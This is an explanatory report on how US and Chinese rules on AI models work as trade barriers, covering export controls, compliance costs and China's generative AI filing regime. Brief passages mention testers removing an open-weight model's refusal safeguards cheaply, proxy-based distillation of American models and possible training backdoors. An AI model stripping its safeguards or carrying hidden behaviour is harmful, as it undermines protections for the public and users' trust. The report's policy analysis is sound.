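# AI rules as trade barriers between the United States and China

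## How AI models cross borders and which rules they meet

An AI model is a trained system, such as a large language model, that answers prompts or carries out tasks. The United States and China both have rules about which foreign models people may use at home and who abroad may use their own companies' models. Both governments justify these rules mainly on security grounds, but some of the rules also protect domestic companies from foreign competition. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) compares a possible US ban on Chinese models with the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the American market.

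Unlike a car, which officials can hold at a port, an AI model arrives as data over a network. A government that wants to keep a model out therefore has to find a company or person to regulate, and who that is depends on how the model reaches its user. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer can keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download. Another company can also get the model through either route and build it into its own product.

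### Hosted services

A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and only the prompts and answers cross the border. People use it through a website or an app, and programs send it requests through an API (an application programming interface, which lets one piece of software call another). *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that the provider can monitor use, close accounts and withdraw the model because it handles every request. The customer loses some privacy and becomes dependent on the provider, which may see the prompts and can end the service.

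A hosted service is the easiest route to regulate. The provider is a known company, its customers usually have accounts, and either government can act without the other's help. The user's government can order network operators to block the service or require registration before launch, as China does through its filing system. The developer's government can tell the provider to refuse foreigners, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 with two models from the American company Anthropic. If a cloud company runs the model on the developer's behalf, governments can regulate that company too.

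A border measure can end open commercial sale of a hosted model but leave much private use in place. According to MacCarthy, China has approved no US model for domestic use and US companies officially refuse Chinese users, yet American models are popular among Chinese researchers and company experts, who reach them through overseas proxies. The Chinese authorities implicitly tolerated this, though they have recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models.

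Some of a model's capability can leave the country even if its weights do not. Just Security notes that a foreign adversary may get what it wants from a model's answers alone. Developers can also use the answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. In a joint November report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of leading American models for this purpose.

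### Downloaded weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says that anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and use it however they like, including for cyberattacks. Users run the copy on their own machines or on rented ones, and need not send anything back to the developer. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. It told congressional investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026).

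This arrangement reduces two of the usual worries about a foreign supplier. The House committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the model runs on American servers, IANS reports. The developer also cannot switch off a copy that somebody else holds, even if it changes the terms for later versions. But the developer's training still shapes how the model behaves, and a business that wants the next version still depends on the developer to publish it.

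Regulating the developer works only before a model's weights are published. Afterwards nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the committees' report, states that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu refused roughly 95 percent of harmful requests until testers, for an estimated $4,400, cut that to between 3 and 6 percent. A safeguard that a government requires, such as a built-in refusal to help with hacking, may not last long if a user wants to remove it.

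The US sanction on Zhipu is easy to misread. The company is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may supply controlled US items without a licence. The listing restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu, but it does not stop American companies from downloading what Zhipu publishes.

The remaining targets for regulation are users and hosts, which include cloud providers and websites that distribute models. Hugging Face is the best known of these websites. MacCarthy suggests requiring hosts to check that foreign open-weight models have passed US safety certifications before offering them. This would cut off the convenient supply, which is probably what most businesses rely on, but it would not affect copies that companies already hold, and a determined user could download the files from a site abroad. A government can also forbid companies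 to run a given model. To enforce the ban, it has to inspect the companies themselves, since there may be no contract, invoice or foreign connection to show that they use the model. This leaves very little for an ordinary import measure to regulate. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that developers can trivially move models between jurisdictions, while the legality of training or deploying them may differ.

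### Inside another company's product

Many people use a foreign model without choosing it, through a shopping assistant or programming tool that a domestic company built on it. The company may have trained the model further, merged it with another or compressed it. Each of these steps produces a derivative model, which can carry a new name. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone.

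When a domestic company builds a product on a foreign model, the government can easily enforce rules against the company, which has an address and assets in the country. But the government often doesn't know that the product contains a foreign model. The EU's AI Act already divides responsibility along this chain. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, the Act separates the provider of a general-purpose model from the provider of a system built on it and from the deployer who uses the system. The system provider depends on assurances from the model provider about how the model behaves. A rule about national origin also depends on information passed along the chain, and that information must stay with the model every time it is renamed. The House chairmen have therefore proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers identify the models behind a product and where they came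 from.

Border measures can't stop anything on this route because the product is domestic, so the rule has to cover what the product contains. How hard it is to comply varies widely by use. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

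### Rules on what comes in and rules on what goes out

A non-tariff barrier is a rule other than a customs duty that makes foreign products harder or more expensive to sell. Tests, registrations and labels can have this effect, as can procurement bans, which forbid a government or its contractors from buying or using a product. The definition does not depend on motive, so a well-founded safety test is also a non-tariff barrier if foreign suppliers find it hard to pass.

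An export control requires a government licence before an item or a technology goes to a foreign country or person. Governments restrict incoming models because of what they might do at home, and outgoing ones because of what foreigners might do with them. A rule against foreign models shelters domestic developers, whereas a control on exporting models loses them customers, which makes a purely protectionist motive less likely. That inference is weaker for controls on inputs such as chips. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have reduced American chipmakers' sales, but they have also helped to keep the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

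Rules on both sides can close the same market at once. American models are not openly sold in China because the Chinese authorities have approved none and the American companies do not offer them there. If China dropped its approval requirement, the companies would still not be offering their models, so the missing sales do not show how much trade the Chinese rule prevents.

The two governments also disagree about what exporting a model means. Under the American order of June 2026, letting a foreigner use a restricted hosted model was an export. China's commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. They would apply when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, as a spokesperson explained in Yicai's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026). Installing a model that contains restricted technology on a customer's servers abroad would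 therefore count as an export, but serving the same model to foreigners through an API, a website or an app would not.

The Chinese draft also places few restrictions on open weights. It excludes technology already in the public domain, and new open-source releases would qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry says in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that, in practice, this would let applicants export as soon as they apply. MacCarthy had written in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. The October draft does not go that far, but new open-source releases would still need a licence, which the ministry could make harder to get.

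Governments shape such rules in response to one another's, to favour their own firms or to spread their own standards. This is called regulatory competition. China's commerce ministry was fairly open about responding to other countries' rules. Its spokesperson denied that the draft was aimed at any particular country, but said that all the major economies had export controls of some kind on these technologies and that China was following international practice.

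### Who makes the rules

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and issued the June order, which Lawfare describes as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests American and foreign models. Its findings matter most when others act on them, such as an agency deciding what to buy. Congress writes the statutes, including those on government purchasing, and its committees investigate. Two of those committees issued the November report on Chinese models, which is not binding. No single American body screens foreign models before the public can use them.

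In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registers public generative AI services before launch, and so decides which of them may operate. The Ministry of Commerce handles exports. With the Ministry of Science and Technology, it keeps the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The October draft would add to that catalogue, and since 16 October 2026 exporters have had to register certain transfers while the ministries settle the final text. On 25 October, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing state media, that the two Chinese developers had clearance to take their models abroad.

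### The market in late 2026

The strongest models are American and mostly hosted, and Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate sales to American businesses (Fortune, 2026). The best open-weight models are Chinese and much cheaper to use. In the ranking that the House committees consulted, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. In testimony to the China Select Committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood estimated that Chinese frontier capabilities were about seven months behind America's.

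The committees' chairmen argue that the assumption of a safe six-month gap has broken down in cybersecurity. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The gap was close to the assumed six months, but more importantly, Zhipu let anyone download a model with a capability that Anthropic had withheld.

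### A US product on a Chinese model

Cursor, a popular programming tool, is made by the American company Anysphere. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Composer 2 carries Anysphere's branding, and the public learned that it was based on Kimi only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A rule could apply to the product at several points.

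Rules can first apply to Moonshot, Kimi's developer, before it publishes the model. China's commerce ministry could require a licence for the release, though under its draft the licence would be automatic. The US government could put Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict supplies to the company but would not withdraw existing copies of Kimi. As of October 2026, the US government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*).

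The websites and cloud companies that distribute or run the weights come next, followed by the agreement between the two firms. A government can review or forbid a deal between an American and a Chinese company, such as Anysphere's use of Kimi, which Quartz describes as a licensed partnership. Airbnb and DoorDash have no such deal with a Chinese developer, so a rule about transactions would not apply to them. More companies may be covered in future, since some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

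The United States can easily regulate Anysphere itself. Congress could require it to disclose the base model, or forbid it to sell anything built on a Chinese one. Rules could also apply to its customers. The House chairmen want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A contractor whose programmers write code in Cursor might breach such a rule, depending on whether it covers derivative models and whether anyone has told the contractor which model Composer 2 is built on.

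## How a compliance rule can shut out a foreign supplier

A government can keep a foreign product off its market without banning it, if complying with its rules costs the supplier more than the sales are worth. Much of this cost is usually fixed, however much the supplier sells. A million-dollar safety test adds a dollar per sale for a supplier that makes a million sales, but a hundred dollars per sale for one that makes ten thousand. Foreign firms often sell less in a country than its own firms do, so they pay more per sale. *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade* (Sykes, 1999) gives the example of a strict limit on car emissions. A foreign manufacturer with few sales in the country has less revenue to cover the cost of meeting the limit, and less practice at complying.

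Foreign firms also pay for knowledge that domestic firms mostly have already. They translate the regulations, hire local lawyers and find out which agency is in charge. New rules are more likely to surprise them, because they are further from the politics that produced the rules. These disadvantages can arise even when nobody intends to keep foreign firms out.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from an expensive regulation if the regulation hurts its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply until its rivals give up. Predatory pricing loses money now in the hope of monopoly profits later, and a large firm loses it faster than a small one. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't need to take that loss, because the rivals produce less straight away and it can then raise its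 price or take some of their customers. It gains even if they all stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small rivals that take the market price as given. Suppose a new rule raises the rivals' cost of producing one more unit by ΔMC, and the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. The rivals cut their output, which raises the price at which the dominant firm can sell its original quantity. The firm gains if that price rises by more than its own average cost, which happens when

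ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share, while ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers' demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. With invented values of 60 percent for σ, 1 for ε and 2 for εₛ, the right-hand side is about 0.44. A rule that adds a dollar to the rivals' unit cost therefore lets the dominant firm charge about 44 cents more, so the firm would gain even if the rule added 40 cents to its own unit cost. The gain shrinks if customers can easily do without the product.

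A one-off certificate doesn't fully fit this model, because it doesn't change the cost of producing one more unit. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature focused on variable costs. A fixed cost mainly affects which firms are in the market. Salop and Scheffman observe that if average costs rise far enough, some rivals leave and others never enter.

People in the AI industry already accuse one another of using this strategy. In July 2026 David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) also quotes an unnamed source as saying that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. Dario Amodei,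 the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that his company had never advocated such a ban and that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. OpenAI signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against premature restrictions on open models.

The opponents of a ban have money at stake too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that software companies such as Replit want cheap models to build on. Amazon, Google and Hugging Face, which all host other developers' models, also signed the letter. Because many parties on both sides have interests at stake, a supporter's motive is a poor guide to whether a rule is justified.

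### Regulatory protectionism

Sykes defines regulatory protectionism as any cost disadvantage that a regulation imposes on foreign firms, if the regulation discriminates against them or the disadvantage is unnecessary for a genuine, non-protectionist aim. The definition doesn't require a motive, so regulators can cause regulatory protectionism through carelessness. A strict emissions limit is not regulatory protectionism, however badly it hurts foreign carmakers, if it applies to everyone and no less restrictive rule would clean the air equally well.

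Sykes argues that this kind of protection is usually more wasteful than a tariff. He imagines a government that makes foreign sellers hire someone to sit on a flagpole and cluck like a chicken for an hour for every unit they sell. If the hour's wage equals the tariff the government might have charged, prices rise by the same amount and domestic producers gain just as much. But a tariff raises money for the government, whereas the flagpole rule uses up an hour of somebody's work. A pointless safety test wastes work in the same way. The comparison applies only if the test is pointless, and most disputes over AI rules are about whether the required tests are useful.

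Protection can also weaken the industry it shelters. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans on Chinese open-weight models would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It adds that American protection against Chinese electric cars has raised prices.

### Why open-weight models are exposed

Amodei describes open-weight models as free apart from the computing power needed to run them. Their developers may earn money from their own hosted services or from licences with large customers, but a company that downloads the weights under a free licence pays them nothing. If a government then requires a certificate or a guarantee for that copy, no seller has revenue from it to cover the cost. Hosts charge for running the model, but many companies can offer the same files, and that competition tends to keep their margins low. The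 two examples below use invented numbers.

In the first case, a government requires a certificate that costs $5 million. After paying its running costs, a host keeps $0.50 for every million tokens it processes. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers measure use.) The host therefore has to process 10 trillion tokens to recover the $5 million. That takes six months if customers send it 20 trillion a year, but ten years if they send it 1 trillion a year, and the model will be obsolete long before then. The developer of a closed model who keeps $5 per million tokens needs to process only 1 trillion to pay for the same certificate.

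Who pays for testing, and how much, depends on what the certificate covers. If it covers the model wherever it runs, each host would rather let another pay, because all of them could then offer the model. If every host needs its own certificate, ten hosts spend $50 million on testing the same weights. If every derivative needs one as well, most would probably never be certified. Governments can reduce the problem by paying for tests themselves or by exempting weaker models. Amodei supports mandatory tests for sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable ones.

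In the second example, a host earns $2 million a year from a foreign model, and a new rule makes it liable for security failures the model causes. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House considered a rule of this kind in 2025. If the host sees a 1 percent chance each year of a $300 million loss, its expected cost is $3 million a year, $1 million more than it earns from the model. The host therefore drops the model, although nobody has banned it.

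A developer could lower the host's expected cost by offering an indemnity, a promise to cover the host's losses. If the developer covers half, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million and the host keeps the model, with $500,000 to spare. Covering any share above a third is enough, provided the host can collect. If the developer promises to cover everything but the host thinks there is only a one in four chance that an overseas company would pay a $300 million claim, the expected cost falls only to $2.25 million and the host still drops the model.

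The developer of a closed model can fund an indemnity from its share of the host's sales. The developer of a free model would take on an expected cost of up to $3 million a year and receive nothing from this host. It might still offer an indemnity to win users or build a reputation, but that would be an expensive way to do so.

The host's decision is also very sensitive to its estimate of the risk. The host breaks even if the yearly chance of a loss is two-thirds of 1 percent, and nobody can reliably distinguish that from 1 percent for an event that has never happened. A cautious host may drop the model at much lower odds, since a single $300 million loss could bankrupt it.

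Losing the model may still be the right result. If the 1 percent figure is correct, other people were bearing $3 million of expected harm each year before the rule, and liability makes the host take that harm into account. This calculation leaves out any value the model had for its users beyond the price they paid. The rule begins to look protectionist if the host of an equally risky American model doesn't face the same liability.

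### Four tests

Four questions help to distinguish a rule that protects the public from one that protects domestic firms. Does the rule apply regardless of where the product comes from? Is there evidence of the risk? Can a foreign supplier comply? Would a milder measure be enough? Sykes finds versions of all four in the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements on product regulation. The questions are useful for judging an AI rule whether or not those agreements cover it.

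A rule that only foreign suppliers must obey is the easiest to suspect of protectionism. In *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade*, Sykes (2017) gives the example of a government that demands more clinical trials from foreign drug makers than from domestic ones, for no apparent health reason. Sykes also notes that a formally neutral rule protects domestic firms if they can comply more cheaply. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, a strict rule for all open-weight models would fall heavily on Chinese developers without mentioning China.

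It can also be hard to say which products a government should treat alike. Sykes imagines a country that bans a cancer-causing chemical in cured beef, much of which it imports, but allows it in cured pork, which its own farmers produce. This looks like protection for farmers, but there may be a less obvious reason, such as people eating much less pork. Regulators are also often inconsistent for purely domestic reasons. With AI, the difficulty is deciding whether to compare a free Chinese model with an American open-weight model or with a closed one that does the same job.

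Sometimes a product's risk comes from its origin. Sykes says a ban on British cattle alone may be justified if mad cow disease is confined to Great Britain. The closest AI parallel is probably a hosted Chinese service, because prompts go to a company under the Chinese government's authority. Applying the same rule to all providers would not address this risk. The argument is weaker for Chinese weights on American servers, where the main origin-specific concern is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour planted in training. Testers might not find one, so a buyer could reasonably treat origin as a warning sign. For misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, Amodei says it does not matter whether an open-weight model comes from China. A rule based on origin should therefore identify a hazard that comes with the origin and apply only where that hazard exists.

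The WTO's agreement on food safety requires scientific evidence for restrictions, though it allows interim measures while the science is uncertain. This requirement decided a long dispute over beef. The European Union banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which American farmers commonly use, and the United States called the ban disguised protectionism. The WTO ruled against the EU because it found the ban was not reasonably necessary for health.

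Evidence about security is harder to judge because an agency may keep it secret, leaving outsiders to decide only whether they trust the agency. Waiting for proof is also riskier with open-weight models than with most products, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Even when there is evidence of a risk, a particular rule may not reduce it. Amodei accepts that open-weight models may be more dangerous than closed ones, but argues that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

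The cost of approval, the waiting time and whether any foreign supplier has ever passed help show whether a foreign supplier can comply. Sykes describes a safety rule that requires a type of airbag made only at home, although foreign types are just as safe, and a compulsory testing laboratory that secretly speeds domestic goods through. Rules written in good faith can produce similar figures. A thorough test may be expensive, and a supplier with few customers will pay more per sale even if regulators are fair. There may be no approved foreign products because nobody applied. If the hazard is the product's origin, the supplier can't comply by improving the product, but it may be able to remove the hazard in another way, such as by letting an American company run the model.

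A milder measure should count as an alternative to a rule only if it works as well. Sykes recommends that regulators specify the performance they want and leave the design to the supplier. For example, a fire regulation can specify how long a door must resist fire but not the door's material. An AI rule could similarly limit how much help a model may give with a cyberattack, whether or not its weights are public. But a government may decide how much risk to tolerate, and WTO law does not weigh a rule's public benefit against its harm to trade, so a very restrictive rule with a small but real benefit can pass. Milder measures also tend to rely on correcting mistakes later, which is difficult once a model's weights are public.

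How well the liability rule in the second example does on the tests depends on how it is written. It would do badly if it covered only Chinese models, without evidence that they fail more often. It would do much better if it covered every model that failed a published security test and limited the liability of hosts that took specified precautions. Hosts might still drop some Chinese models, but because of a problem that the developer could fix.

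### Loosening rules to keep up with a rival

Governments can also compete by regulating less. In *International Trade and Domestic Regulation*, Staiger and Sykes (2009) noted that earlier formal work had found a possible race to the bottom in regulation, whereas most WTO disputes were about rules that were too strict. American AI policy shows both tendencies. Officials are considering new restrictions on Chinese models, while many politicians warn that restricting American developers would help China.

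The warning rests on plausible claims that compliance takes engineers away from research, that reviews delay releases in a field where the lead is a matter of months, and that investors and researchers may move to countries with lighter rules. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States should out-innovate China and not burden developers with "European-style regulations". Sacks argued that year that the Biden administration had hamstrung American companies with its executive order on AI without asking whether China would do the same.

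Some evidence suggests that compliance is expensive. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, equal to 355 engineers working full time for a year. But that law is a foreign competition rule for very large platforms, so the figure is a poor guide to what a domestic safety rule would cost an AI developer.

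In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than unregulated development takes away.

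On the first, he notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. A country that drops its safeguards may therefore accept permanent risks for a lead of a few months. This is a good argument against expecting a permanent victory, but it can also support the other side. If the lead is about seven months, as Mahmood estimated in April 2026, a six-month delay could use up most of it.

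Abiri replies that well-designed rules need not cause such delays. Companies in a British programme for testing financial products under supervision won approval 40 percent faster than others. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration and labour rules.

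Most of Abiri's evidence compares good regulation with bad regulation. A ten-month drug review is better than a 27-month one, but a developer with no review would still be faster. Abiri concedes that bad rules do harm, and cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on bank risk, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest. His evidence supports quick and predictable reviews more than it supports the claim that safety involves no tradeoff.

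The third assumption is the most important and the hardest to test. Abiri argues that unregulated racing makes countries less secure, because dangerous capabilities soon spread to adversaries and criminals. He says deregulation increases the danger from cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then from biological weapons, and eventually from systems nobody can control. If he is right, even a rule that slowed American developers could improve American security, though one country's rule can't stop its rivals from releasing a dangerous model.

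Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, dispute the claim that regulating AI at home would amount to unilateral disarmament. China has had rules on recommendation algorithms since 2021, on synthetic media since 2022 and on generative AI since 2023, and more than 700 models had completed its filing process by the end of 2025. They add that Beijing tried to support its own chip industry by discouraging Chinese labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than the domestic ones available. They argue that a country racing for capability above all else would have bought them. Such a country might also have refused them, though, if it expected a long race and wanted to stop depending on American suppliers.

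Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence contradicts ITIF's statement that Chinese firms face "no comparable burden at home", but it does not show that the burdens are equal. According to Abiri, Chinese regulators held back the search company Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months, but most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. He cites another scholar, Angela Zhang, who regards China's approach as deliberately lenient and thinks it may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. Graylin and Rosenwasser also accept that heavy rules can entrench incumbents. On balance, China's record shows that Beijing does regulate AI, but not how much an American rule would cost.

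### When strict rules spread

Competition between governments can also make rules stricter. California set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers built cleaner cars to sell there. Other states then adopted its standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide, even where local law doesn't require it, because one standard is cheaper than several. She expects this when the market is large, the regulator is capable and strict, the customers can't move away, and making separate versions of the product would be costly.

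AI models only partly meet the last condition. The provider of a hosted model can offer different features in different countries, or not offer the model in some countries at all. American developers do not sell their models in China, so they have little reason to change what they sell elsewhere to comply with Chinese rules. But users everywhere can download the same open-weight model. If a Chinese developer trains a model to satisfy its own regulators and publishes the weights, Chinese regulation will affect some of what users abroad get from the model.

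Strict standards can also spread because companies that already meet them want other governments to adopt them, so that competitors have to pay to comply too. The Cato Institute's *Regulatory Protectionism* warns that campaigners and commercial interests join forces behind rules that restrict imports unfairly. Such an alliance is a good reason to examine a rule closely, although the campaigners may still be right about the danger.

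## How China's registration system keeps foreign models out

China's main rules on generative AI require a company to go through an official review before it offers a generative AI service to the public. Reviewers examine the model's training data and outputs. The rules do not ban foreign models, and a foreign developer could pass in principle, but it would have to accept Chinese inspections and train its model to comply with Chinese censorship.

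These rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They took effect that August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an unofficial English translation in an online archive of AI laws.

### Who has to file

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those offered through an API. Companies, universities and research institutes may develop or use generative AI without filing, as long as they don't offer it to the public. Under these rules, a Chinese software company can let its programmers use an unapproved American model, but it can't put that model into an app for consumers.

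A service offered to the public needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. A chatbot clearly qualifies. Regulators seem to read the phrase broadly, since a Mercedes-Benz in-car assistant and iPhone features that summarise emails and tidy up photos have both gone through the process.

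The requirements depend on where a company gets its model. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for companies entering the market, developers must complete a full filing for any model they build, fine-tune or deploy themselves. A company whose app calls a model that somebody else has already filed only needs to register the app with a local CAC office. An app built on an American API doesn't qualify for this simpler process, because the American model has no filing.

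American open-weight models can enter China more easily. A Chinese company could download one, train it further and apply for a filing in its own name. The Interim Measures require base models to come from lawful sources, but those sources need not be Chinese. The Chinese company would have to get the model through the review, and the American developer would probably earn nothing.

Lawyers at Fangda Partners describe the process as a "dual filing", in which a generative AI product needs an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a separate generative AI filing with the provincial CAC (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). The provincial office does not make the final decision. The city of Beijing recommended the Mercedes-Benz assistant, which several national authorities then reviewed, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's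 Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The process typically takes two to five months, though this varies a lot, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*.

Because applications go through the local office, a foreign developer in practice needs a Chinese subsidiary. Mercedes-Benz used its Chinese sales company and Apple used a company in Shanghai. A subsidiary has staff and assets that Chinese authorities can reach, which some American developers may see as a bigger drawback than the paperwork. Under the Measures, if a service that operates from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC tells other agencies to use "technical measures" to block it.

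### What the reviewers look for

The Interim Measures require services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Providers are legally responsible for a model's answers as the producers of that content. When users do something illegal with the service, providers must act against them and report it to the authorities. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request, although inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

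A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets numerical requirements for these duties. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally only recommended, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration, so an applicant would be unwise to ignore it.

Before a developer collects training data from a source, such as a website, it must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the developer may not use any of the source, even the parts with nothing wrong. If the source passes, the developer must check again after collecting the data, and filter everything that remains before training.

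The standard also sets a test for the finished model. At least 90 percent of sampled answers must be free of all 31 types of risk that the standard lists. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. A developer therefore can't meet the standard by making the model refuse every political question. According to Tech Jack Solutions, which publishes compliance guides, an application includes a self-assessment, a list of filtered keywords, a set of test questions and a separate bank of questions that the model should refuse.

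These requirements are harder to meet for a model that already exists. The standard defines model-generated content as what comes directly out of the model, before any other processing. A filter between the model and the user apparently wouldn't help the model reach 90 percent, so an American developer would have to retrain it. The 5 percent limit is even harder to meet, because American developers did not choose their data with it in mind, and foreign news sites that report critically on the Chinese government might well exceed it. Removing a source after training generally means training the model again. Chinese developers face the same limit, but they can plan for it from the start.

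Regulators may not enforce all of these requirements. CSET doubts whether the stricter ones are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and update their models often. Lenient enforcement would help a foreign applicant only if officials were equally lenient with its model.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax also helped to write the standard, and every organisation listed as a drafter is Chinese. They probably would not have agreed to tests that their own models could not pass. The standard may fit Salop and Scheffman's example of a product standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing. But governments everywhere consult domestic industry on technical standards, so the list of drafters is weak evidence of what they intended.

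### The filing number and the register

According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a company that has launched an AI app must state which filed or registered service it uses, including the model's name and its filing or launch number. This information must appear in a prominent place or on the product's details page. China already has a simple version of the "AI bill of materials" that the House chairmen want in the United States. If a company like Anysphere launched its programming tool for the Chinese public, it would have to name the model the tool runs on.

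By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and another 955 apps or functions had registered. The figures at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Regulators cleared more filings in the first ten months of 2026 (497) than in all of 2025 (446). ChinaTalk notes that the register lists model families rather than individual models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry and most updates do not appear. A developer already on the register can apparently improve its model without repeating the whole process, which gives it a considerable advantage over a newcomer.

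China's register may include one American model, depending on how one counts Apple's filing. MacCarthy wrote in July 2026 that China had approved no US model, and nothing announced since then suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has obtained a filing. But Apple completed one that same month for Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) counts it as a large language model with its own filing number, alongside two from Alibaba. Apple therefore has an approved AI service in China, and perhaps an approved model, though the service relies on Alibaba for much of what it does.

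### Labels on AI-generated content

The Interim Measures already required labels on generated images and video. The more detailed Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which have also applied since 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label. One is for people, such as a line of text, a mark on an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip. The other, for software, is in the file's metadata and identifies the provider and the piece of content.

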